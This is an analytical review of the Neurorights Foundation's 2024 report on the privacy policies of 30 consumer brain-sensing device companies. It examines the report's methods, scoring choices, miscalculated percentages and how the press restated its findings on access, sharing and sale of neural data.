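# "Safeguarding Brain Data": the 2024 review of consumer neurotechnology companies' privacy policies

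## What the report examined and how it was done

*Safeguarding Brain Data*, by Jared Genser, Stephen Damianos and Rafael Yuste, is a 100-page study of the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sell brain-sensing devices to the public. The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy organisation, published it on 1 April 2024. The report compares these documents with six data protection standards from around the world. It is meant for companies, investors, people thinking of buying a device, and the governments and international bodies that might regulate the market.

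Genser, a human rights lawyer, is the foundation's outside general counsel and runs the firm Perseus Strategies, where Damianos is director of technology and human rights. Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, co-founded the foundation and chairs it. The foundation campaigns for neurorights, meaning human rights protections applied to devices that record or alter nervous system activity. The most important of these here is mental privacy, the ability to keep one's mental activity from being disclosed. In 2022 Genser and Yuste, with Stephanie Herrmann, reviewed the main human rights treaties and concluded that the treaties left users of such devices poorly protected. The 2024 report therefore comes from people who wanted new rules before they read the policies, and it supports the laws the foundation campaigns for. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and readers can look up many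 of the clauses behind them because Genser and colleagues quote them. Their position matters more where a clause is ambiguous and scoring it requires judgment.

### What the devices record, and the gap in US law

Most of the devices in the study use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp or in the ear pick up the combined electrical activity of large numbers of brain cells. A consumer EEG headset sends this signal to an app, which turns it into a score for calm or focus, a sleep report or a command in a game. "Safeguarding Brain Data" calls such recordings neural data, which it defines as information that a device obtains by directly measuring the brain, the spinal cord or the peripheral nerves. It defines consumer neurotechnology as wearable devices that can collect neural data and that people can buy without going through a doctor, clinic or researcher.

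How much neural data reveals depends heavily on the equipment. "Safeguarding Brain Data" notes that doctors already use EEG to detect epilepsy, but its other examples come mostly from implants and laboratory machines. An implant let a paralysed man write at 18 words a minute, and researchers using fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood flow in the brain, recovered the meaning of stories that volunteers were listening to. A headband with a few electrodes is a much cruder instrument. Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no case of anyone using current EEG systems to identify a person. They argue that because companies keep recordings, databases grow and decoding software improves, a recording that reveals little today may reveal a lot later. This is plausible, but they also call it indisputable that consumer neural data will soon be identifiable, and they cite no study that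 shows this for a headset in their sample.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that companies intend for the treatment of medical conditions. A company that sells a headband to "optimise focus" makes no medical claim, so it generally avoids those rules. "Safeguarding Brain Data" quotes the researchers Anna Wexler and Peter Reiner, who compare this with dietary supplements. Supplement makers avoid having their products classed as drugs by never claiming to treat a disease. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects information that healthcare providers and insurers hold, and a company selling headbands online is neither. HIPAA can therefore protect data from a headset used in a clinic but not data from the same headset used at home. When the report was written, no US state had yet passed a law on neural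 data.

"Safeguarding Brain Data" examined privacy policies because consumer privacy in the US rests largely on notice and consent: a company discloses what it does with data, and the user agrees. Genser and colleagues reason that most of the uses they fear, such as mining brain recordings for commercial insight or passing them to third parties, would be legal once the user had accepted a policy describing them. For many buyers, then, the policy is both the main limit on the company and the only explanation they get. This reasoning applies less well in Europe and California than in most of the US. According to the report, European law requires a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary, and California has a comparable rule. These duties still apply after a user accepts the policy.

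### Choosing the companies

The research team began with an internet search for products on sale or open for pre-order. A product had to meet two criteria: consumers could buy it, and it collected neural data. The criteria shut out several neighbouring kinds of device:

- brain implants, which require surgery and which regulators treat as medical devices;
- other devices classified for medical use;
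- products that companies sell only to other businesses, such as SmartCap's Lifeband, a headpiece that detects microsleeps in transport and factory workers;
- wearables that track only the heartbeat, eye movement or other non-neural signals, which put Apple's Vision Pro headset just outside the study;
- devices that stimulate the brain without measuring its activity.

These distinctions were hard to make in practice, and the team had to ask several companies who could buy their products and what data the products collected. "Safeguarding Brain Data" does not give the search terms or the number of products rejected, so readers cannot tell how much of the market at the time the 30 companies covered. Eleven of the companies have their headquarters in the US, seven in the European Union and four in Canada. The other eight are in China, India, Israel, Serbia, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK.

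The authors sorted the products by their advertised use. Price played no part in the selection, and it varies enormously.

| Type | Companies | Examples, with the prices listed in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness | 23 | Muse meditation headband with subscription, $267 to $362; Bía sleep mask, $389 to $1,499; NeurOptimal brain-training system, $7,995 to $10,995 |
| Entertainment | 2 | NeuroSky headset for games and apps, $129.99; MyndPlay headsets for games and films, $251 to $505 |
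| Research | 5 | BrainAccess EEG kits, $431 to $1,508; OpenBCI's Galea, which combines EEG with mixed reality, $25,000 |

The report includes research products because hobbyists can buy them too. It assesses each company rather than each device, and some companies share hardware. Myndlift, for instance, runs its training programme on the Muse headband, so one person's recording may fall under the terms of two companies in the sample.

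"Safeguarding Brain Data" lists 27 of the 30 companies as selling EEG devices. Two more, Bía and Mendi, use near-infrared light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood. Their devices measure something in the brain, but they don't fit the report's definition perfectly, because it requires direct measurement and the report elsewhere describes blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The remaining company is harder to fit to the definition.

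### The Flow headset

Flow Neuroscience, a Swedish company, sells a headset for treating depression with transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak electric current through the scalp into the brain. "Safeguarding Brain Data" excludes devices that only stimulate, but it includes this headset without explaining the exception. It lists tDCS as the headset's technology and mentions no sensor.

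The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes no component that records brain activity. The components include a headset that delivers a current of 2 milliamperes, disposable pads, a smartphone app, a server and a web platform for clinicians. The company does collect sensitive information through the app, which logs stimulation sessions and asks the user to fill in a depression questionnaire every week. This is health data by any ordinary standard, but it is not neural data as the report defines it.

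Genser and colleagues also write that the headset is "not technically a medical device" because anyone can buy it without a prescription. This confuses how a product may be sold with how regulators classify it. People in the UK can buy the headset over the counter for £399, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA clears first at-home device for depression*, but the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Flow Neuroscience* profile lists it as a class IIa wearable medical device. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, also assessed it as a treatment for depression, with a clinician following progress remotely. The classification predates the report. Flow Neuroscience's *At-Home Brain Stimulation* dates the headset's European certification to 2019 and stresses that its CE mark means something very different from the CE mark on a wellness device. The FDA also records sales for major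 depressive disorder in the EU and the UK since that year.

A product with this purpose never really qualified for the wellness route in the US. The company applied for approval on 28 September 2023, six months before the report appeared. The FDA (2025) restricted the headset to prescription use in its approval letter of 8 December 2025. The headset launched in the US in September 2026, as Pennic (2026) reported in *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder*.

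By the review's own criteria, Flow should have been excluded both because it does not measure the brain and because it is a medical device, but it stayed in the counts. This has little effect on the percentages, since removing one company out of 30 changes any of them by about three points at most. For example, Flow is one of only four companies whose policies mention data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than the purpose needs), and without it the share falls from 13% to 10%. The error matters more for what the figures mean. "Safeguarding Brain Data" reports that 29 of the 30 companies appear to have access to users' neural data, but those 29 include Flow, whose headset seems to produce none.

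### Collecting the documents

For each company, the researchers gathered the privacy policy and any terms of service, terms of sale, licence agreements and similar texts, which the report calls policy documents. Most were linked at the bottom of the company's website. From August 2023, the researchers also wrote to every company by email or through a web form. They described the report, asked how the product worked and requested copies of any agreement that a user must sign. They sent two more messages over the following months to companies that did not answer.

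Eleven companies replied, and none of them sent a policy that the team had not already found. The other 19 may have terms that the team did not see, because some companies show users a further agreement when they open an account in the app. The team counted only what a buyer could read on the website before paying, which is a fair test of whether people can make an informed purchase but a weaker guide to the terms that eventually govern their data.

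"Safeguarding Brain Data" also used the replies to measure how well companies respond to consumers. But the messages were a poor substitute for a consumer's question because they announced a study of the company's conduct. A company might pass such a message to its lawyers yet answer a customer the same day, or it might answer the message promptly and neglect customers.

Eight of the 30 companies had only what the report calls a web-only policy, which covers visits to the website and contains nothing about data from the device. The team left these policies out of the analysis but kept the companies in the total, so each counts as having no stated protection, whatever it does with the recordings. This choice affects nearly every percentage in the report.

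Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed only the content of policy documents, and they make no claims about the companies' intentions. A company's practices can differ greatly from what its policy suggests. The Austrian company g.tec told the researchers by email that its Unicorn headsets send recordings only to the user's own computer and that it uploads nothing. It had written no agreement for the device because, it said, it tracks no user data. Its website policy did not include this information. The American company Neurable promises on its homepage to encrypt users' data and never to sell it, but its privacy policy is vague about security and does not mention encryption. The researchers scored the policy and put the homepage promise in a footnote. A gap in a policy can hide bad practices as well as good ones, and it is easier to hold a company to a policy than to an advertisement.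 However, the executive summary goes beyond the content of the policies when it refers to "broad gaps between international standards and actual data practices", because the researchers had no way of observing actual practices.

### Coding the policies

After a first reading of all the documents, the team settled on five themes: how well a company informs its users, what data it collects and stores, who it shares that data with, what rights users have over it, and how the company keeps it secure. The researchers then wrote a code book, a list of questions to ask of every document, such as whether it mentions a retention period and whether users can delete their data. For each question, a researcher chose a code, such as "yes", "no" or "unclear", and copied the wording that supported the choice. Two researchers coded each document separately, and a third joined them when they disagreed.

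Double coding is good practice. Studies that use it usually report how often the coders agreed, because frequent disagreement suggests that the questions were vague or the texts hard to classify. Genser and colleagues do not report this figure. The 30-page appendix contains company profiles, with prices, product descriptions and links to the policies, but neither the code book nor a table of the codes. Readers can check a policy themselves, but they cannot see how the team scored that company on a given question unless the report's text names the company.

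Where the report names companies, some of its decisions look debatable. For policy changes, it accepted only notice that is likely to reach the user, such as an email or a message in the app. It places EMOTIV among the companies that pass, although EMOTIV's policy allows the company to give notice by posting the new text on its website. NeuroSky's policy similarly allows either an email or a prominent notice in its app or on its site, but the report places NeuroSky among the companies that might email users but might not. The report also contradicts itself about Healium, which sells a meditation system. According to the chapter on data collection, Healium's policy lists EEG data as personal data, but according to the chapter on security, the same policy does not explicitly mention neural data. The two statements cannot both be right, and without the codes nobody can tell which one the totals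 reflect.

None of this suggests that the broad pattern is wrong. Two careful readers will nearly always agree on whether a policy mentions encryption at all. They may disagree on questions that depend on words such as "meaningful", and with only 30 companies, classifying one differently changes a result by more than three percentage points.

### The six standards

"Safeguarding Brain Data" measured the policies against six instruments. Three are binding: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The other three are not: the privacy framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the data protection principles of the Organization of American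 States (OAS). Genser and colleagues chose these six as the best-established data protection standards in the world.

"Safeguarding Brain Data" argues only that brain recordings deserve at least the protection that other sensitive data already receives. It does not claim that the six instruments fit neural data well. Laws often protect "biological" data, which people usually take to mean substances such as DNA, and "biometric" data, which suggests fingerprints and iris scans, but an electrical signal from the brain may be neither. The report also states that a company whose policy falls short of the six instruments has not necessarily broken any law. This is obvious for some pairings of company and instrument, since no company in the sample has its headquarters in Africa.

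The six instruments also differ from one another. All six give people some way to have their data corrected or deleted, but "Safeguarding Brain Data" interprets only the GDPR and the OAS principles as containing a right to withdraw consent. It includes that right in its minimum standard for user rights mainly because it regards the GDPR as the best law available. Three of the six have no explicit rule on changes to a policy, so the report infers a duty to notify users from the general principle of transparency. These choices are reasonable for an organisation that wants better protection, but the "minimum standards" that so many companies fail to meet are the report's own composite of the six texts, and on some points the composite is stricter than most of them.

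## What the policies said about collection, user rights and security

Genser and colleagues turned their coding into a series of tests and reported how many of the 30 companies passed each one. For most tests, a policy passed if it mentioned the subject. Because the eight companies with web-only policies automatically failed most tests, the table also gives each rate for the other 22. The rates in the last column were calculated for this reference.

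| Test | Companies that passed | Share of all 30 | Share of the 22 with a device policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a policy that covers the device | 22 | 73% | – |
| Replied to the researchers | 11 | 37% | – |
| Promises effective notice of policy changes | 10 | 33% | 45% |
| **Meets all the information tests** | 4 | 13% | 18% |
| Mentions neural data | 13 | 43% | 59% |
| Mentions data minimisation | 4 | 13% | 18% |
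| Discusses how long it keeps data | 19 | 63% | 86% |
| **Meets all three collection tests** | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| Lets users withdraw consent | 16 | 53% | 73% |
| Lets users delete data | 14 | 47% | 64% |
| **Offers both rights** | 12 | 40% | 55% |
| Mentions de-identification | 17 | 57% | 77% |
| Mentions encryption | 6 | 20% | 27% |
| Promises notice of security breaches | 5 | 17% | 23% |
| **Meets all three security tests** | 3 | 10% | 14% |

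The web-only policies affect the results most on retention and user rights. They account for eight of the 11 failures on retention and eight of the 16 on deletion. The results for data minimisation, encryption and breach notices are poor whether or not these policies are counted. Rates out of 30 measure how often companies in this market publish a given assurance, while rates out of 22 measure how thorough the device policies are. The figure of 22 slightly overstates device coverage because it includes NeuroSky, which had a policy for one learning app and none for its other products.

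The executive summary also contains two incorrect percentages. It gives the eight web-only companies as 30% of the sample, although eight of 30 is 27%, the figure it gives a few lines earlier. It then puts the share of companies that tell consumers nothing about the handling of neural data at 60%, but the correct figure is 17 of 30, or 57%. The 60% seems to come from adding the mistaken 30% to the correct 30% for the nine companies whose policies cover the device but never mention neural data. "Nothing" is also too strong for those nine, since their rules on "personal data" may cover brain recordings without naming them.

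### Information before purchase

Only four of the 30 companies met the full information standard, which required a device policy, published contact details, a reply to the researchers' messages and a promise of effective notice when the policy changed. All 30 gave contact details and ten promised effective notice, so six of those ten must have failed only because they did not reply.

The policies differed on how users would learn of changes. Bía promised to email them. Flowtime said it would let users review a material change before deciding whether to continue, and iBand+ said it would ask for fresh consent where the law required it. Most companies just posted the new text on their websites. BrainAccess had users agree that they were responsible for checking for updates, and EMOTIV treated continued use of its services as acceptance.

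Even a user who reads every update may not understand what the device reveals. Headset users cannot choose which brain signals to disclose the way they can leave a question blank on a form. The subject is also hard for specialists in other kinds of data. Open Knowledge Foundation's *the neurotech booth at rightscon that never happened* (2026) describes how its staff prepared to show consumer devices at a conference. The organisation had worked with data for over two decades, but nobody on the team knew much about neural data, and they had to learn the jargon on the boxes and in the manuals.

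### Collection and retention

The 13 companies that mentioned neural data used many names for it. Bía called it biometric data, Muse and Neurosity listed brainwave patterns under "sensor data", and Mendi described blood oxygen levels in the prefrontal cortex. Four companies mentioned data minimisation: Bía, BrainAccess, Flow and Mendi. None of the 30 companies stated the minimum amount of data its service needed.

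Retention periods ranged from a single session to an unlimited period. According to FocusCalm's policy, EEG data stayed in the app on the user's phone and the app deleted it after each use. Muse deleted personal information when the user closed the account or after a period of inactivity, which the company could set at up to ten years. Eleven companies kept data for as long as they considered necessary. IDUN Technologies, which said it stored only anonymised data, set no limit.

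Two companies passed all three collection tests. The clauses that Genser and colleagues quote show that they were Bía and Mendi, so no maker of an EEG headset passed. Neither policy is especially protective. Bía passed on retention by disclosing that it kept members' data for an indefinite period after they left. Mendi deleted personal data 60 days after a user closed the account, but its policy listed brain data and personal data separately, so the deadline may not have applied to brain data. A company could pass these tests by disclosing a practice that the GDPR forbids, such as keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

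### Withdrawal and deletion

Eighteen companies offered users the right to withdraw consent, the right to delete data, or both. Many limited these rights by location. Myndlift listed both among the rights of EU residents, while iBand+ and Earable offered deletion to Californians. Such clauses largely repeat what the law requires. If a policy omits the right to deletion, EU residents can still request it, but they will not learn of it from the policy. Users in places without such a law may have no right to deletion.

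Using these rights could mean giving up the product, or could have little effect. Neeuro told users who wanted to withdraw consent to stop using its products immediately and write to the company. Almost all the companies that offered deletion reserved the right to keep some data. Some exceptions were routine, such as legally required records or payment details held by a shop platform, but the exception for de-identified data was more important. EMOTIV said it would keep pseudonymised or aggregated EEG data for research and to improve its services, and Muse, Narbis and Flowtime also reserved the right to keep using de-identified data. A company could therefore respond to a deletion request by removing the user's account, name and email address but keeping the brain recordings.

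### Security

De-identification was the most common security measure, but only IDUN said it de-identified everything it collected. Others said they might do so for a particular purpose. Healium, for example, said it sometimes removed personal details from a sample of its cloud-stored data for internal development. EMOTIV gave each user's EEG data an identification number separate from the one attached to the person's name, but the user's account linked the two numbers.

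The encryption test covered different levels of protection. Flowtime, BrainAccess and OpenBCI named TLS or SSL, which protect data travelling between a device and a server but not data stored on the server. EMOTIV and Bía also mentioned encrypting stored data. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) found similar gaps in the policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, fitness trackers and virtual or mixed-reality headsets. Only Apple stated that its own employees could not read the biometric data it encrypted. Six others claimed to encrypt some kinds of data, but only EMOTIV made clear that this included biometric data.

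Genser and colleagues applied a looser standard to breach notices than to policy changes. They did not count website postings as effective notice of a new policy. Yet they cite mBrainTrain as a company that notifies users of breaches, even though its policy allowed it to do so by email or by a conspicuous posting on its website.

### Whether brain recordings count as personal data

All 22 device policies referred to personal data or personal information, and many of their protections applied only to that category. Some never defined it. Others defined it by examples such as names and addresses, or as anything that could reasonably be traced to a person, and left readers to work out whether a brain recording qualified.

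Two companies said explicitly whether EEG data is personal information, and they disagreed. EMOTIV stated that it was not, because it "does not and cannot identify you". Healium listed EEG among the data that "by itself, can identify you as an individual". A promise to delete personal information would therefore have to cover EEG recordings under Healium's definition, but not under EMOTIV's.

Magee and colleagues explain that most privacy laws do not treat de-identified or aggregated data as personal, so companies often need no consent to use it. At the time of their analysis, California's law protected biometric data only if it could establish someone's identity. The law could have covered a brain recording used as a password but not the same recording used to infer the wearer's mood.

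EMOTIV's position is hard to defend for data it holds itself. Under the GDPR, data stored under a code number is still personal data if the holder can link it back to the person, and EMOTIV could do this through its user accounts. The position is stronger for an outside researcher who receives the recording without the account. In Chile, whose constitution has protected brain activity since 2021, the Supreme Court ordered EMOTIV in 2023 to delete a former senator's brain data.

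### Whether EEG can identify people

Genser and colleagues agree with Healium, at least about the future. They write that some neural data can already identify a person when combined with other data, and that one day all of it will. They know of no case of this happening with EEG data so far, and consider it unlikely while consumer databases are small.

"Safeguarding Brain Data" conflates several risks that require different evidence. First, a company may store a recording with an IP address or account number that leads to the user. This can happen however uninformative the brain signal is, and the company can reduce the risk by separating or deleting those details. Second, someone may match an unnamed recording to a known person's recording, as police match fingerprints. This requires a reference recording and a signal that is distinctive and fairly stable over time. Third, a recording might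 reveal a condition such as epilepsy without revealing who has it.

"Safeguarding Brain Data" offers weak evidence that people could be identified from their neural data in the future. It cites a study that detected signs of cognitive decline from the way people used digital devices, and argues that search-engine use tied to an IP address could likewise lead to someone's neural data. But that study concerned finger movements and did not match anyone to a brain recording. The review also compares neural databases with the genetic databases that have helped police find suspects. The comparison is imperfect because a person's DNA barely changes and relatives share much of it, whereas an EEG signal varies with sleep, attention and electrode position.

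Consumer equipment is another reason for caution. Companies design consumer headsets to be stylish or unobtrusive rather than to make the best possible recording, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* Even so, EEG can reveal broad states such as tiredness and anxiety. Wexler and Reiner found little evidence that consumer EEG products change mental states or behaviour as advertised. This does not settle whether the recordings can identify people, since a device that fails to improve focus can still record a signal that differs consistently from person to person.

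More recent work supports some of the concern. *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that researchers have identified individuals from EEG recordings. It also describes a 2026 study from the University of South-Eastern Norway, which found that EEG recordings, and measurements computed from them, can contain sensitive information specific to a patient. This makes EMOTIV's unqualified "cannot" difficult to accept, though it doesn't establish that all consumer recordings will become identifiable. Picking a person out of a group whose earlier recordings are on file is much easier than identifying someone with no recording on file. But a company with years of sessions from the same customers has those earlier recordings, so the risk depends partly on how long it keeps them.

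### The claim that devices need 1/10,000 of what they record

Genser and colleagues argue that companies collect far more data than they need. They say a company collects gigabytes to terabytes of data, compresses the file to about a hundredth of its size and uploads it. By their estimate, the device needs only about a hundredth of the compressed file, or 1/10,000 of the original information. The passage cites no source for these figures.

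The quantities look too large for a simple headband. A device with four electrodes that records 250 two-byte readings a second from each would produce 2,000 bytes a second, or about 58 megabytes in an eight-hour night. It would take about 17 nights to fill a gigabyte and more than 47 years of nightly use to fill a terabyte. Research headsets with more electrodes produce more data, and a company's whole database could reach terabytes, but the passage describes individual brain scans.

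The calculation also treats a smaller file as holding less information, but some compression methods shrink a file without discarding anything. 1/10,000 of the headband's output would be one two-byte number every ten seconds. That might be enough to display a focus score, but the software still has to analyse the full signal to produce it.

The complaint that companies collect too much data can hold without the number. If an app can calculate the score on the phone, the company may not need to upload or keep the raw recording. FocusCalm's policy and g.tec's reply to the researchers both described this kind of arrangement, which also shows that not every company uploads recordings.

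### Evidence about company practice

In November 2026 the magazine *Science* published a year-long investigation, with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, of how companies use such recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reported that consumer companies had accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG. Several were using it to develop brain foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems that learn from large collections of brain data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. These companies' privacy policies did not at first state this use explicitly. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) point out that brain data has historically come from clinical and research settings with strict rules. Consumer companies can collect it without following most of those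 rules.

The 2024 sample included Interaxon, the Canadian maker of Muse. Bradbury reports that the company trained a model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings without explicitly telling them. It removed names and email addresses first, but researchers cited in Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) warn that this may not eliminate the privacy risk. When *Science* asked about the training, Interaxon's chief marketing officer agreed that users should be explicitly informed, and the company added the use of de-identified data for machine learning to its policy. Users who now object have limited options, because it is extremely difficult to remove one person's influence from a trained model. Interaxon was apparently not trying to hide the model itself, as the National Education Policy Center notes that Muse's Athena headset is advertised as having an "AI-driven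 Foundational Brain model".

Muse had done fairly well in the 2024 review. Its policy mentioned EEG data, retention and de-identification, and the company reserved the right to keep using de-identified data after a user left. If that wording was still in force during the training, it arguably permitted the training, but few users would have guessed that. None of the counts in the 2024 review measured how specifically a company described its purposes. Magee and colleagues did examine this, and found that most of the companies they reviewed relied on broad phrases such as "providing the Services".

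The *Science* team also reviewed the policies of 57 companies that collect brain data. According to Bradbury, 11 had web-only policies and four had none, together 26% of the sample. That is almost the same as the 27% with web-only policies in 2024. The comparison gives no sign that disclosure has improved much, though the samples differ, so it doesn't measure a trend.

A privacy policy may describe better protection than users get, and FocusCalm is a possible example. Hunterbrook Media's *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China* reports that FocusCalm's maker, BrainCo, "apparently harvested" brain data from schoolchildren and elite athletes. Hunterbrook has a sister investment firm, so its claims about a company preparing to go public call for some care. Genser and colleagues also describe a Chinese primary school where another BrainCo headband, the Focus 1, reportedly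 sent pupils' data to the company's server and the teacher. BrainCo said the product was for concentration training, not monitoring. Neither account shows a breach of FocusCalm's promise to delete recordings after each use, but that promise covers only the FocusCalm app, and a company can run other products under quite different terms.

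## Access, sharing and sale: how the best-known figures were derived and reported

Genser and colleagues report in the 2024 review that 29 of the 30 companies appear to have access to neural data, that 29 can share data with third parties, and that over 85% can sell it. These are the review's best-known figures, and all three include companies whose policies do not address the practice in question. Such companies make up about a third of the sharing figure and nearly all of the sale figure.

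| Practice | Policies that allow or imply it | Policies that rule it out | Unclear or not mentioned | Figure in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data with third parties | 20 | 1 | 9 | 29 (97%) |
| Selling data to third parties | 2 | 4 | 24 | 26 (87%) |
| Disclosing data for legal requests | 17 | 0 | 13 | 17 (57%) |
| Transferring data in a merger or company sale | 12 | 0 | 18 | 12 (40%) |

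The report gives no such breakdown for access.

### Access to recordings

"Safeguarding Brain Data" explains in a footnote how it arrived at 29. It found a presumption of access in every policy, "either by explanation or by omission", so a policy counted as a sign of access whether it described the collection of EEG data or never mentioned it. Based on the policies alone, the total was 30 out of 30.

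The one exception was g.tec, which had told the researchers by email that its Unicorn headset uploads nothing. Some of the 19 companies that never replied may have similar products. The researchers had asked the companies for product information and copies of agreements, so even a company that replied had no particular reason to say it could not see its users' recordings.

FocusCalm should arguably have been a second exception. Genser and colleagues include it in the 29, even though they conclude from its policy that EEG data does not go to the cloud. The company writes the app and could change what it does, which might justify including it, but g.tec also supplies software for its headset. If anything, FocusCalm's assurance was firmer because it appeared in a published policy.

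Without FocusCalm and Flow, whose headset seems to record no brain activity, the figure would be 27 of 30. At most 12 of those 27 companies have a policy that mentions neural data, so for the majority, access is assumed. The assumption is probably sound in most cases, since apps that keep a history of sessions often store it online. "Safeguarding Brain Data" also states that most companies in this market use cloud servers, though it cites no source.

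The second half of the finding, that the companies provide "no meaningful limitations" on access, involves a judgment about two policies. EMOTIV's policy restricts EEG data to the user and a limited number of staff, who may use it only to maintain security and provide the service. Mendi's allows only staff who strictly need personal data to access it. "Safeguarding Brain Data" discounts both limits because the companies set the terms themselves, but it does not say what would count as a meaningful limit. Scepticism about EMOTIV's limit is fair, because the same policy lets the company keep pseudonymised EEG data for scientific research, which goes beyond providing the service.

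### Sharing, legal requests and mergers

The sharing figure has the most support in the documents. Of the 22 companies with a device policy, 20 (91%) say they may share personal information in some circumstances, one rules it out, and one does not mention sharing. Another eight companies have web-only policies. Genser and colleagues write that consumers can assume these eight, and the one that does not mention sharing, "likely do share data", and so count 29 companies that "can and may" do so in practice.

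Much of this sharing is routine. Flowtime passes information to affiliates and service providers that process it on Flowtime's instructions, and BrainAccess requires the outside firms it uses to keep the information confidential. Almost any company that rents server space or hires a payment processor needs a clause permitting this kind of sharing. The GDPR does not count a contractor that handles data on a company's instructions as a third party.

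The six standards behind the review do not forbid sharing. They mostly require some combination of disclosure, consent and safeguards, and several give people a right to refuse. The review does not count how many companies offer that choice, so its figure does not separate companies that meet these conditions from those that ignore them.

Some clauses are more concerning. Myndlift may give academic researchers a user's EEG data and cognitive test results, along with age, gender and health details, after removing the name and contact information. mBrainTrain may disclose non-identifying information for "industry analysis, demographic profiling and other purposes", and OpenBCI may do so "without restriction". If a company decides that a brain recording does not identify anyone, clauses like mBrainTrain's and OpenBCI's let it share the recording with anyone it chooses. "Safeguarding Brain Data"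 describes this practice as common but gives no number for it.

The figure of 20 also refers to personal information, not specifically to neural data. Many policies leave it unclear whether brain recordings count as personal information, so the figure doesn't show how many companies may share those recordings.

Seventeen of the 30 companies state that they may disclose data to comply with legal requests. This count is a poor measure of users' exposure, because a company generally has to obey a valid court order whether or not its policy mentions one. None of the companies promises to resist such requests, which is a more useful finding. The genetic testing company 23andMe, by contrast, told its customers that it used "all practical legal and administrative resources" to resist them.

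Twelve companies say that users' data may pass to a new owner in a merger, acquisition or sale of assets. Muse's policy also covers insolvency and treats personal information as a transferable asset. OpenBCI says it will make reasonable efforts to notify users before their information is transferred. Genser and colleagues want companies to obtain each user's consent and remove the neural data of anyone who does not give it.

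For legal requests and mergers, "Safeguarding Brain Data" counts only companies with an explicit clause, but for sharing and sale it also counts companies without one. This is inconsistent, and excluding companies without a clause is odd for legal requests, where a missing clause gives the user no protection.

### Sale

Of the 30 policies, two imply that the company sells data, four state that it does not, and 24 do not mention sale. "Safeguarding Brain Data" adds the 24 to the two to get 26 companies, or 87%, and concludes that data from "over 85%" of the companies can be sold under certain circumstances. Its chapter on sale does not name the two companies or quote the clauses, so readers cannot judge how strong the implication is.

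Without the eight companies that have web-only policies, the figure would still be 18 of 22, or 82%, because 16 of the device policies don't mention sale either. 9% of the device policies imply a sale.

Genser and colleagues first write that the extent to which companies can sell data "is unclear", and their table of results separates the three groups. But they end the chapter by writing that the policies suggest that "acquiring, sharing, and selling data is common". Two implied cases out of 30 do not support the claim that selling is common.

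### What a missing clause can show

A hypothetical example shows how far the figures depend on assumptions. Suppose a company's policy covers only its website, including cookies, IP addresses and payment details, and the company never answered the researchers. Because the policy does not mention brain recordings, the company is counted among the 29 with access "by omission". The coders mark its position on sharing as unclear, and "Safeguarding Brain Data" then includes it in the 29 that can share. It is also one of the 24 that do not mention sale, and therefore one of the 26 that can sell. The company appears in all three figures, although the researchers know only that it has published no policy for its device.

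g.tec's case is stranger. It had written no agreement for its headset, so it was presumably one of the eight companies with web-only policies. If so, its email took it out of the access figure but left it in the other two. It would then count as able to share and sell data that, according to the authors, may include neural data, even though they accept that it cannot see its users' recordings.

Reading policies this way is reasonable because a company whose policy doesn't rule out selling data can sell it without breaking its word, and in a US state without a privacy law there may be little else to stop it. A company that sells no data now, or a later owner, could also start doing so. Someone choosing a headset can't inspect the company's servers and would be wise to assume it may do anything its policy doesn't rule out. Interaxon used Muse recordings to train an AI model when its policy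 did not explicitly mention that use, which shows that such caution is sometimes justified.

But this argument about what a company could do provides no evidence of what any company does. For example, unless Neurable's privacy policy repeated its homepage promise never to sell data, the company is one of the 24 that the researchers treat as able to sell it. Yet the promise is some evidence of Neurable's practice, and US regulators can act against false advertising.

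The argument is also weaker where privacy law is strong. According to the review itself, the GDPR requires companies to inform people before sharing their data, and California's law requires businesses to disclose sales and let consumers opt out. If a company covered by either law doesn't mention sales in its policy, selling recordings anyway would probably be illegal, at least if the law treats them as personal data. However, California's law exempts many small businesses, and some companies in this market are very small.

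The sale figure is therefore best understood as the number of companies whose policies do not rule out selling data. This is useful to someone buying a device, but it does not estimate how many companies sell brain recordings.

### How the authors and the press repeated the figures

The Neurorights Foundation presented the report at a press conference on 17 April 2024, the day Colorado's governor signed the first US law on neural data. Over the next two years, journalists and the authors often stated the findings more strongly than the report had.

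The access finding was the first to lose its qualification. Neurotech Reports' *Regulating Neural Data* (2024), a trade newsletter article, kept the original wording that companies "appear to have access". By December 2024, two of the report's authors had dropped "appear to". Pauzauskie, Genser and Yuste wrote in *Protecting Neural Data Privacy*, an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA Neurology*, that 29 of the 30 companies "have access" to neural data. Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices* used the same words. This wording presents an assumption about many of the companies as fact.

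Other accounts described access to the data as ownership or control of it. In the April 2024 issue of its newsletter, *Neuroage*, the Neurorights Foundation wrote that 29 companies "become proprietors of all the neural data" from their devices, but the report contains no finding about ownership. A *Nature* feature, which *Scientific American* republished in November 2025, described nearly all the companies as having "complete control" over the data and concluded that most could use it as they pleased, "including selling it". This is hard to reconcile with the 14 policies that let at least some users delete data and the 16 that let them withdraw consent, though those rights are limited.

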